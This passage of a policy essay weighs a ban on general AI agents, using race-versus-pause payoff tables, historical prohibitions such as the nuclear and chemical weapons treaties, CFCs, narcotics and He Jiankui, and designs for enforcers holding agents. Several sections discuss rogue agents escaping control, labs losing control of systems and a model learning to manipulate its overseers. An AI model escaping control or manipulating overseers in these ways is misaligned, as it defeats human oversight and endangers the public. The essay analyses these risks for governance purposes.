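Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows what has to be true for such a claim to hold, using a model in which two states can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. This preprint has not had peer review, and Aguirre and another co-author work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

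In the version below, if the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 100 points and the loser gets nothing. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, in which case each state loses 200 points. The states are evenly matched, but when both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the model's formula gives a state that races against a pausing rival an 82% chance of winning. The first number in each cell is A's average payoff and the second is B's.

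| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | −6, 45 |
| A races | 45, −6 | 12.5, 12.5 |

A does better by matching what it expects B to do. If B pauses, A gets 50 by pausing and 45 by racing; if B races, A gets 12.5 by racing and −6 by pausing. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, but both states much prefer mutual pausing. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust".

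Now suppose A thinks there is a chance q that B is secretly racing. A should pause only if

50(1 − q) − 6q > 45(1 − q) + 12.5q

which holds while q is below about 21%. The next table repeats the calculation with other costs and with a smaller advantage for the winner.

| Cost of losing control | Most doubt restraint can survive if the loser gets nothing | Most doubt if a safe loser gets 30 points |
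|---|---|---|
| 100 | None: racing always pays | 15% |
| 200 | 21% | 58% |
| 400 | 69% | 88% |

The top left case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both paused. The dilemma ends if governments come to fear a loss of control more or expect to gain less from victory.

The belief that victory would be decisive is therefore very damaging. Trump said after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that an earlier remark of this kind sets the winner's advantage in the model to its maximum. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* disagrees, arguing that America's nuclear deterrent keeps it secure and that China's pursuit of AI dominance isn't an existential threat. If so, the loser would be safe and keep much of what it has, and states could exercise restraint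 despite much more doubt. The submarine example is the best reply to CSIS, because a rival's research might defeat the loser's deterrent.

Restraint is harder for a state that is behind. If A would win 90% of the time when both pause, B gets 10 points by pausing and about 18 by racing, while A would still prefer to pause. An article in Lawfare argues that a close race is the best time for a truce, whereas Roussel and colleagues warn that a race is most likely near parity. Their formulas partly support the Lawfare article. Evenly matched states can both pause if the penalty for losing control exceeds about 160 points, but if one state is a 90% favorite, the penalty must exceed about 370.

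That is a problem for some American policymakers who, according to Mahmood, plan to extend the US lead to as much as two years before negotiating. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a mutual deal. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times similarly warns, in *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, that talk of arms control could entrench the existing gap.

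Restraint is also easier in the model than it would be under a permanent ban. When both states in the model pause, each still expects an even chance of winning safely later. Under a permanent ban nobody wins, and a state that cheated successfully would have the race to itself. With the first table's numbers, cheating would be worth 55 points on average (85 for the chance of a safe win, less 30 for the chance of losing control), so life under the ban would have to be worth more than 55 points. Drexler's services would help by leaving less for a lone agent to win.

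### Why a government might race anyway

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the basic case against restraint, which is that security is relative, so a state that pauses while its rival continues immediately becomes less secure. Governments tend to respond to the immediate danger of defeat by a rival rather than the future danger from misaligned AI.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a more troubling argument. Each side may believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The extra benefit of being first is then

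D(π_self − π_rival)

where D is the damage from a catastrophe and each π is the chance that the side in question builds its AI safely. If a government puts its own chance at 85%, its rival's at 70% and the damage at 200 points, it gains another 30 points by going first. In the earlier tables, greater fear of catastrophe made restraint easier. Here greater fear makes racing more attractive. Bessent's CNBC interview shows the same reasoning, since he called Chinese models dangerous and said that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

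This argument compares going first with going second. If neither side builds the system, both avoid the danger, so the argument loses its force once each government can see that the other has stopped. Rivals have other reasons to avoid a race. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a threatening American lead could make adversaries more likely to take extreme preventive action. In the game Root (2026) analyzes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a single round ends with both countries sabotaging each other, and the prospect of "wonder weapons" makes matters worse. Root finds that growing catastrophic risks could eventually create conditions for cooperation.

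The outcome then depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model in which states can comply, race openly or cheat in secret until advanced AI arrives. A state that can't monitor its own AI industry can't prove its compliance. Verification also deters less as advanced AI gets closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is persuasive for governments that fear a loss of control and can check on each other, but the military understanding of November 2026 provides no way to check.

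### A ban with a military exemption

Exempting bounded weapons would weaken the services defense only slightly. A missile interceptor, or a drone with a fixed target list and a few hours of battery, is unlikely to become a rogue agent. Many governments could keep such weapons and still join a ban on general agents.

A military exemption for general agents could be tolerable if there were a strong defense against runaway agents. Suppose only five militaries kept general agents, and each had a 1% chance per year of losing control of one. If the defense stopped 99% of the runaway agents, the risk of irreversible harm over ten years would be about 0.5%. But a military agent might be much harder to stop than a hobbyist's. Its builders may have designed it to defeat security systems, and it may start on a secret network that the defense can't monitor. If the defense stopped only half of the runaway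 agents, the risk would be 22%.

The exemption would be much worse during the preparation period, because no defense would be ready and the exempt militaries could be among the few actors able to build the most dangerous agents. The exemption would also make every government doubt its rivals more. In the first table, restraint collapses once that doubt passes 21%, and a secret program that the treaty permits could easily raise it that high. Other armed forces would then want the same exemption, so there would probably be more than five builders.

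A ban could still support the services defense if it exempted weapons by task and required military systems to have the same expiry dates and access limits as civilian ones. RAND recommends verification methods that don't expose sensitive information, which might make some checks acceptable to armed forces. Long-running cyber agents would be the hardest to include, because intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to keep them and inspecting one could expose the operation it was carrying out.

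## What do earlier bans on valuable technologies show?

Governments have often tried to ban things that armies, companies or ordinary people wanted to keep. In *Global prohibition regimes*, Nadelmann (1990) studied why some of these bans succeed, using examples such as piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and the killing of endangered animals. States came to forbid each of these activities in both their own criminal law and international law.

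Nadelmann describes international bans as passing through up to five stages. At first, most societies accept the activity, and governments often take part in it. Then religious groups, legal scholars and other campaigners persuade people that it is evil. In the third stage, they press every state to make it a crime, and in the fourth, police act against it in much of the world. Only some bans reach the fifth stage, in which the activity survives on a small scale in obscure places. Even with commitment and money, a ban gets that far only if police can detect and stop the activity, which new technology can make easier or harder. General agents are early in this sequence, since companies openly advertise products they call agents while campaigners are drafting treaties against the most dangerous AI.

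### Three treaties on weapons

*Regulating Global Security* later extended Nadelmann's idea to weapons of mass destruction, which states themselves build and want.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. A government that gives up the bomb loses some security and prestige. An ally's protection can replace part of that, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps members with civilian nuclear power. The IAEA also inspects their nuclear sites, but it can't punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force.

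Iran shows how this works in practice. It began a secret nuclear program in the late 1990s, and an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Years of sanctions led to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance, and Iran then began to break the limits. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Three of them never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it.

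The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. It bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons, and its inspectors oversee the destruction of existing ones. By July 2023, members had destroyed everything they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Most armies gave up little, because conventional explosives serve much the same military purpose. Syria used chemical weapons anyway and obstructed the inspectors. The other members imposed a mild penalty, suspending some of its rights under the convention.

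The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 members but has no inspectors. The United States had already ended its offensive program, which began in 1943 and turned seven germs and toxins into weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its program. In April 1974, it created Biopreparat, an agency supposedly for developing civilian medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people at five major military research institutes and a network of factories that could serve civilian or military purposes. The complex at Obolensk, near Moscow, had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two stories tall. Another plant opened at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, in 1982. The agency's scientists engineered bacteria that could resist many antibiotics, and others that produced peptides and caused disease in unexpected ways.

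Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program but underestimated its size. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat biologist, defected to Britain and revealed that the program was ten times larger than they had thought. Kanatjan Alibekov, its second most senior scientist, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed his account. The Soviet Union never faced a formal penalty for the program.

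Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, suggests that whistleblowers may be slow to expose a banned project. If it employed an average of 15,000 people from 1974 to 1989, it had used about 225,000 person-years before an insider of Pasechnik's rank exposed it. Soviet scientists couldn't travel freely or talk to reporters, so an American AI laboratory would probably leak much sooner, but a secret government program might not.

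The Soviet biological weapons program also weakens the view that substitutes make people give up a weapon. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, yet it built biological ones too, under a treaty that gave neither superpower a way to check on the other. Wasil and colleagues attribute this to the lack of verification and the reliance on self-reporting. They add that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. AI companies would have the same objection to inspectors reading their code.

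### Catching illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Other chemicals could also keep food cold and buildings warm, and the same manufacturers could often sell them. According to *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, developed countries stopped first and developing countries followed, and all of them agreed to end nearly all production of the two main CFCs by 2010.

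Emissions of CFC-11 began to rise in 2013, although scientists had expected the leaks that still come from old foam and refrigerators to shrink. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers noticed the rise. The amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling by 0.8% a year, and the decline slowed to about 0.5% a year. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which pointed to a source in the north.

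The global measurements came from 13 remote stations, according to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021). To find the source, researchers used two more stations in East Asia that are sometimes downwind of Chinese industry. They measured the extra CFC-11 in each pollution plume and traced it with wind data, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

| Period | Global emissions (tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (tonnes a year) |
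|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Investigators on the ground also found signs of continued production, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The CFCs were most likely used in insulating foam. Scientists published the global finding in 2018, and the treaty's members responded by reminding each other of their duty to report production and asking for more information about possible sources. Emissions had fallen back to their old level by 2019. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* suggests that prompt reporting, followed by action from Chinese industry and government, may explain the fall.

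The violation released between 120,000 and 440,000 extra tonnes, but Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that it will delay the ozone layer's recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years globally, so the ozone layer could tolerate several years of cheating. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the increase, with a very wide margin of error. Nobody has located the rest because too few monitoring stations can trace emissions to a region.

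*Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* reports that Chinese emissions of dichloromethane, an ozone-depleting chemical that the Montreal Protocol doesn't cover, grew from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. If global dichloromethane emissions stay at the 2019 level, they could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about five years, while illegal CFC-11 emissions could delay it by at most about three. A ban on general agents could fail in the same way if its definition of them left out an equally dangerous system.

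### Why the drug ban leaks

Governments began to control opium, morphine and cocaine early in the twentieth century. *Change is Possible*, by Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter, finds that the international rules have almost always focused on supply, and that until 1961 they mainly regulated the trade rather than prohibiting it. The 1961 convention banned production and trade except for medicine and science. Sweenie's *The Relationship between Norms and Hegemony* (2014) reports that this convention had 184 members by 2014, and that two later conventions had 183 and 189. It attributes the ban's survival largely to American power.

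These treaties are nearly as universal as the one on chemical weapons, and many countries punish violations with long prison sentences. Yet 154 countries report illegal cannabis growing. The trade in opium and coca has also continued, even though Afghanistan, Myanmar and Mexico have grown more than 95% of the world's opium poppies and coca grows in only eight countries. Advanced chips come from even fewer places, and their makers operate openly and under much stronger governments than opium farmers do.

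The main difficulty is demand, because a person who wants heroin usually won't accept something else. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) shows that reducing an illegal trade through enforcement costs society more when demand is inelastic, meaning that customers keep buying when the price rises. Suppose police raids raise a drug's price by 20%. If sales fall by only 10%, the remaining sellers take in 8% more money. If customers have a good substitute and sales fall by 40%, the sellers' income falls by 28%, and enforcement drives sellers out of the market.

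Even so, the drug ban has been of some use. Caulkins (2025) argues that prohibitions often shrink a market, but that they also require costly enforcement, provide income to criminals and make each remaining sale more harmful. *The modernisation of treaty regimes* (2018) criticizes the drug treaties for adapting less well than environmental ones. Slow adaptation would also be a problem for AI, where a technical definition can be out of date within a year.

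### He Jiankui and the limits of professional disapproval

Many countries banned reproductive cloning after scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. The UN adopted only a nonbinding declaration, in 2005, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Countries also set their own rules on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit. Most parents don't need either technology, because ordinary fertility treatment, donated sperm or eggs, and embryo screening give them much of what they want.

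The biophysicist He Jiankui edited embryos anyway. An official Chinese investigation, quoted in *Making sense of it all*, found that he secretly assembled a team in June 2016 and deliberately avoided supervision. Starting in March 2017, he used forged ethics documents to recruit eight couples. In each couple, the man had HIV and the woman did not. He's team tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells.

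Doctors can wash sperm to help men with HIV have uninfected children. But Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so He Jiankui's team sent other people to take the required blood tests. The couples could not legally get this substitute for gene editing in China, which may have made them easier to recruit.

In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of genome-edited twin girls in a video on YouTube. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement against his work the next day. A third edited child was born later. He Jiankui and two colleagues pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). One colleague got two years and the other a suspended sentence.

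He Jiankui, who has since left prison, was charged with practicing medicine without a license. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* points to obvious gaps in China's rules at the time. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, covers the implantation of edited or cloned embryos.

He Jiankui hid the project for more than two years and then revealed it himself. Someone who builds a general agent for fame might do the same, but someone who wants money or power would have good reason to keep it secret. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* notes that his financial ties to companies and his support from institutions remain unclear, so it is still hard to say who else stood to gain from his work.

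### Where general agents fit

The last column compares general agents with each of the six cases.

| Ban | Who gained from the technology | Substitute | Visibility of violations | Penalties | Compliance | General agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | Partial: allies' protection, civilian reactors | Fair: large plants and rare materials | Sanctions, air strikes | Nine armed states | Similar if building one takes a huge data center, otherwise harder to find |
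| Biological weapons | Armed forces | Good: other weapons | Poor: plants with civilian uses, no inspections | None for the Soviet Union | 189 members, but a vast secret Soviet program | Similar: the same chips run services and agents |
| Chemical weapons | Armed forces | Good: conventional explosives | Good for use, fair for stocks | Syria lost some membership rights | 193 members, declared stocks destroyed, use in Syria | Harmful use may be visible, but possession is not |
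| CFCs | Chemical and foam makers | Good: other chemicals | Very good: the gas spreads worldwide | Mainly exposure and national enforcement | Nearly complete, with a temporary rise of 13,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year | Similar substitutes for most buyers, but no trace in the air |
| Narcotics | Growers, traffickers, users | Poor for most users | Poor: many small, secret sales | Long prison terms | More than 180 members and a large illegal market | Similar for people who want the agent itself |
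| Cloning and heritable editing | A few researchers and parents | Good for most parents | Poor until somebody talks | Three years in prison for He | No confirmed clone, three known edited children | Similar small teams, but copies can spread |

Training an agent seems much easier to detect than running one. Training a new frontier model is close to the nuclear case, because it takes a great many chips that few companies can make. But if merely running a model were catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, as *The Closing Window* points out, and enforcement would look more like drug policing.

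### How much of an agent's value can services supply?

The bans on CFCs and on drugs were both nearly universal. The clearest difference between them is that heroin buyers want the banned substance itself, whereas refrigerator buyers had no attachment to CFCs. When Drexler argues that agents offer "no compelling value", he is in effect likening them to CFCs. Customers want finished code or a new medicine, and services can provide these.

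How strong the penalties have to be depends on how much value is left over. Suppose an agent is worth V to a buyer and services supply a share s of that value. The buyer then gains by breaking the ban if

(1 − s)V > dF

where d is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. If an agent is worth $1 million to a company and services supply 95% of that, the company gains $50,000 by breaking the ban. With a 20% chance of getting caught, a fine of more than $250,000 is enough to deter it. If services supply only 60%, the fine has to exceed $2 million.

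For most commercial work, s is probably close to one, because a bounded service can work without approval for each step. This seems to answer Gwern's argument about speed, which is that removing a human checker can make some jobs almost eight times as fast. If a company stops its system for an hour every week while someone reviews the work and renews its permissions, it loses one hour in 168, or 0.6% of the running time. Services can therefore supply most of the gain from autonomy, as long as the law limits how long a system runs rather than requiring a person to approve everything it does.

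A cyber agent in an enemy's network is harder to replace because contacting its owner for a weekly renewal could expose it. The share s is also low for someone who wants power over everyone else, and about zero for a researcher who wants to create an artificial mind. Nobody has measured these shares.

These exceptions are a serious problem because the least dangerous people are the first to accept good substitutes. If services satisfy 99% of 500 capable actors, the five who remain are likely to be unusually determined. Suppose each has a 10% chance per year of releasing a rogue agent, instead of the 1% used earlier. The chance of at least one disaster over ten years is then more than 99% with no defense, and about 5% with a defense that stops 99% of rogue agents. Most of the protection still has to come from the defense, even though a substitute this good would almost end the market for an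 ordinary product.

He's case also suggests that governments shouldn't make AI services hard to get, because countries without good services would have more reason to build agents. The nuclear and chemical agreements offer their members help with peaceful uses of the technology, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI agreements could similarly provide for sharing safe applications. AI companies would also have less reason to oppose a ban on agents if they could earn nearly as much from services, much as CFC makers could sell the replacements.

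### Can these cases tell us much about AI?

None of the six technologies could have multiplied a country's output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that there are few precedents for restricting a technology that could, and that the closest may come from the Industrial Revolution. England tried to stop skilled workers, machines and blueprints from leaving the country, but people smuggled them out from the 1780s to the 1840s, when Parliament repealed the restrictions as futile. Foreign mill owners had no good substitute for English machines. The English case is a strong argument against expecting countries to give up AI altogether. But a ban on general agents would still leave them with AI services, so it would resemble the English case only if agents were far more productive than services.

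The answer can also depend on which cases are chosen. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes how one writer on AI draws on the space race, in vitro fertilization and the internet, while another draws on aviation and atomic energy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers the nuclear and chemical treaties the strongest precedents, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports common objections to the nuclear comparison, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the large role of private companies and other non-state actors in AI. The six cases here are all famous, so they leave out bans that governments never agreed on and violations that nobody discovered. If defectors had not revealed Biopreparat, for example, the biological weapons treaty might now seem to have worked.

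Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of a substitute from that of visibility or moral disgust. Substitutes should help because fewer people will pay to break a ban when they have an alternative, and that argument is more convincing than the pattern in the table.

AI models are also harder to eliminate than chemical weapons. A tonne of nerve gas is gone once inspectors destroy it, but a developer can delete a model in front of them and keep a copy on another drive. Copies need chips to run, so governments can still limit how many agents operate at once, but they can't eliminate the files needed to create more.

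Failures could also do much more harm. The world had several years to respond to the illegal CFC-11, and Biopreparat operated for fifteen years before Pasechnik defected, but a rogue agent might do irreversible harm in days. If AI services provided a strong defense, a ban violated as much as the Montreal Protocol might be good enough; otherwise it would need an almost perfect record. Among these bans, only the one on human cloning has no confirmed violation, but very few people wanted a clone.

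## Could the enforcers keep agents that everyone else is denied?

Most of those bans treat every country alike, but the nuclear treaty lets five states keep weapons that it forbids its other members to have. A ban on general agents might need a similar exception for its enforcers. The enforcers can accept the same ban as everyone else if AI services can find and stop rogue agents by themselves. Otherwise, somebody has to keep general agents to stop others from having them.

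The answer may depend on where the enforcers work. In a country that cooperates, they could use AI security services that expire unless renewed. In a hostile country's networks, requesting a renewal could expose the service, so the enforcers would want an agent for the same reason that spies do. Their need for agents would grow as more countries shut them out.

Letting enforcers keep agents makes the world safer only if they rarely lose control of them. In the earlier example, five determined builders each have a 10% chance per year of releasing a rogue agent. If services alone stop 90% of these agents, the risk of irreversible harm over ten years is 39%, and if enforcers with their own agents stop 99%, it is 5%. But an enforcer may also lose control of its own agent, which probably nobody could stop because it would be among the strongest in the world. The table adds this danger to the 5%.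 All the numbers are invented.

| Number of holders | Each has a 0.1% yearly chance of losing control | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 14% | 43% |
| Five | 10% | 42% | 93% |

One careful holder of agents is much better than services alone. A single careless holder is slightly worse than none, as are five holders with a 1% chance each.

### Five recognized holders

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, members with them promise to pursue disarmament, and all can cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty recognizes only five states as holders of nuclear weapons, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members must accept inspections, while the five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to them. The same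 five have vetoes in the UN Security Council, so each can block a penalty against itself.

The holders' promise to disarm has no deadline. In January 2025 the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads, 90% of them American or Russian (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The treaty's members review it every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a dispute over Iran. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement to improve the review process. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, the five holders were to blame for keeping meaningful new disarmament steps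 out of the draft. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw splits over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

Yet the treaty remains in force, and few countries have built the bomb. An unequal bargain can evidently last for decades after the excluded members start to doubt the holders' promises. A similar bargain over agents might not last as long. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious similar limit for AI. Holders of agents would therefore have more reason to keep improving them, and the excluded countries would have more to fear.

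### One owner for the whole world

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe's study is mostly about why the offer failed.

The first version came in March from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose consultants included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough. Under its plan, a UN Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and carry out the weapons research itself. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would dominate if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could keep peaceful reactors, using uranium that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Uranium can't be made safe in this way, though experts believed at the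 time that it could. The modern equivalent would be an AI service that nobody can turn into an agent, which Aguirre concedes may be hard to make.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this version relied on openness and American-Soviet cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until near the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn what the Soviet Union had and then walk away. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium reserves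 and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to show both first.

The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months and punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would remain. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions were enough to defeat the plan.

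Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown the Americans where to bomb. American commanders wanted atomic weapons to defend Europe, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, though it ended in August 1949. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Some Americans wanted to force Moscow to accept the plan. The military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic facilities if it refused.

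Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a deal might have been easier if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. The United States and China are better placed in that respect today. But AI is in other ways harder to control than the bomb was in 1946, because private companies develop it, many countries already have it, and it is hard to see what a rival is doing.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest modern equivalent of the Authority. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above about 10²⁴ operations, make cloud companies block them, and deny AI chips to countries that didn't join. Narrow AI would remain legal. MAGIC's researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would stop if they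 couldn't.

Many countries could join the ban, but only a few carefully selected experts would do the most advanced research. The other members would receive the results, starting with scientific breakthroughs such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility, and they don't explain how members would vote or who would run the monitoring agency they mention. *Taking control* (2023) also makes MAGIC responsible for preventing illegal AI development elsewhere, so the same body would hold the most dangerous systems and enforce the ban.

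MAGIC would need to exist before the technology spread, and it is already too late for some models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model, took nearly six times as many operations as MAGIC would allow.

### A coalition that keeps rivals out

Leading countries could also agree to deny the technology to everyone else. Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, has some features of such a coalition. By June 2026 it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. On November 15 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect sensitive technologies from theft, illicit transfer and "acquisition by hostile actors" (full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026).

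The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding (The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*) and does not restrict its members' own AI. Jacob Helberg, the American official responsible for Pax Silica, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). The United States leads the group, nobody inspects its members' AI projects, and the declaration offers outsiders nothing.

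The State Department has said that Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate any country. According to VOA, China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing closed, exclusive groupings in AI. China had already launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and it soon had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Kazakhstan belongs to both that organization and Pax Silica. According to The Standard, China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, so Pax Silica still depends on a country it would have to exclude.

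If such a coalition tried to ban agents, it would have to look for them in countries that refused to admit its inspectors. Of the three designs, this one would give the enforcers the strongest reason to keep agents themselves.

### Keeping the enforcers' own agents under control

Inspectors could watch one or two sites far more closely than hundreds, and could even be present whenever anyone gave an agent new powers. But in the table, five holders with a 0.1% chance each are much safer than one with 5%, which suggests that the holders' care matters even more than their number. OpenAI's accident of July 2026 shows that even a leading laboratory can lose control.

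*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what a careful holder might do. It considers a project controlled by the US government and takes no position on whether there should be one. Any technician who suspected danger could have a designated colleague halt a training run at once. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. Going ahead would be much harder than stopping, because a board of technical experts would have to approve by a supermajority at four points: before training began, after the first stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to additional systems.

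At each of these points, the technical team would have to show that the risk was acceptably low. Nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designers to show that the expected rate of large core meltdowns is less than one in 10,000 years. A single holder that met this standard would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the ten-year risk. But nobody can yet make such a case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to need pauses.

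A research project can stop for six months, but if the enforcers switch off their agents for that long, rogue agents elsewhere will have more freedom. The enforcers would need services that could protect the world during the pause. If those services could protect it for six months, the enforcers might not need agents at all.

### Who could give the orders?

Whoever controls the only legal agents could use them to seize power at home or dominate other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal power grab among the crises her project should plan for. She also wants its leaders to plan how to use a decisive advantage without violence and while respecting their adversaries' sovereignty, though she admits this may be impossible.

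Shared control would reduce the danger of abuse. Suppose five governments run the agents together, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse them. If three must approve any use of the agents, and their intentions are independent, the chance of misuse falls to 0.9%. But governments may also block legitimate operations, for instance to protect an ally. If each refuses 20% of the time, a three-vote rule blocks 6% of legitimate operations, while giving every government a veto blocks 67%.

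The assumption of independence is doubtful. If three of the five are close allies who always act together, the chance of misuse is back to 10%. The Soviet Union had a similar worry in 1946. D.V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. That was one reason the Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto, which Baruch wanted to abolish so that no violator could use it to protect itself.

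One compromise is to let any member switch the agents off but require several to agree before using them. This would make a coup harder, but a government with a secret project could switch the agents off just before they found it. The compromise works better if services do the routine policing under rules that no single member can suspend, and the agents are only a last resort.

### Keeping the monopoly

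Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be one of the most secure places on Earth, with computers cut off from the internet and scientists working in separate groups. Anyone who leaked classified information could go to prison. They cite the Manhattan Project, which kept the nature of its work secret even though it employed 130,000 people at its peak.

The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from the American public much better than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a scientist with the British team, passed information to Moscow. The Americans gave away more in the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that they published in August 1945. The Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet officials compared its first two editions and noticed that the second left out a mention of an unexpected problem with the reactors at Hanford, a clue that may have helped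 their own program. MAGIC would have similar trouble deciding what to share. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that methods MAGIC developed for safer, smaller models might make the largest existing models more powerful.

Even with stolen bomb designs, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build factories. A thief who copied an agent's weights would need only enough chips to run them, and would then have an agent designed to defeat security systems. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights. This favors a few heavily guarded sites over many commercial ones, although foreign intelligence services would know where to look. Shared control also makes secrecy harder, because each partner brings in more people who might leak.

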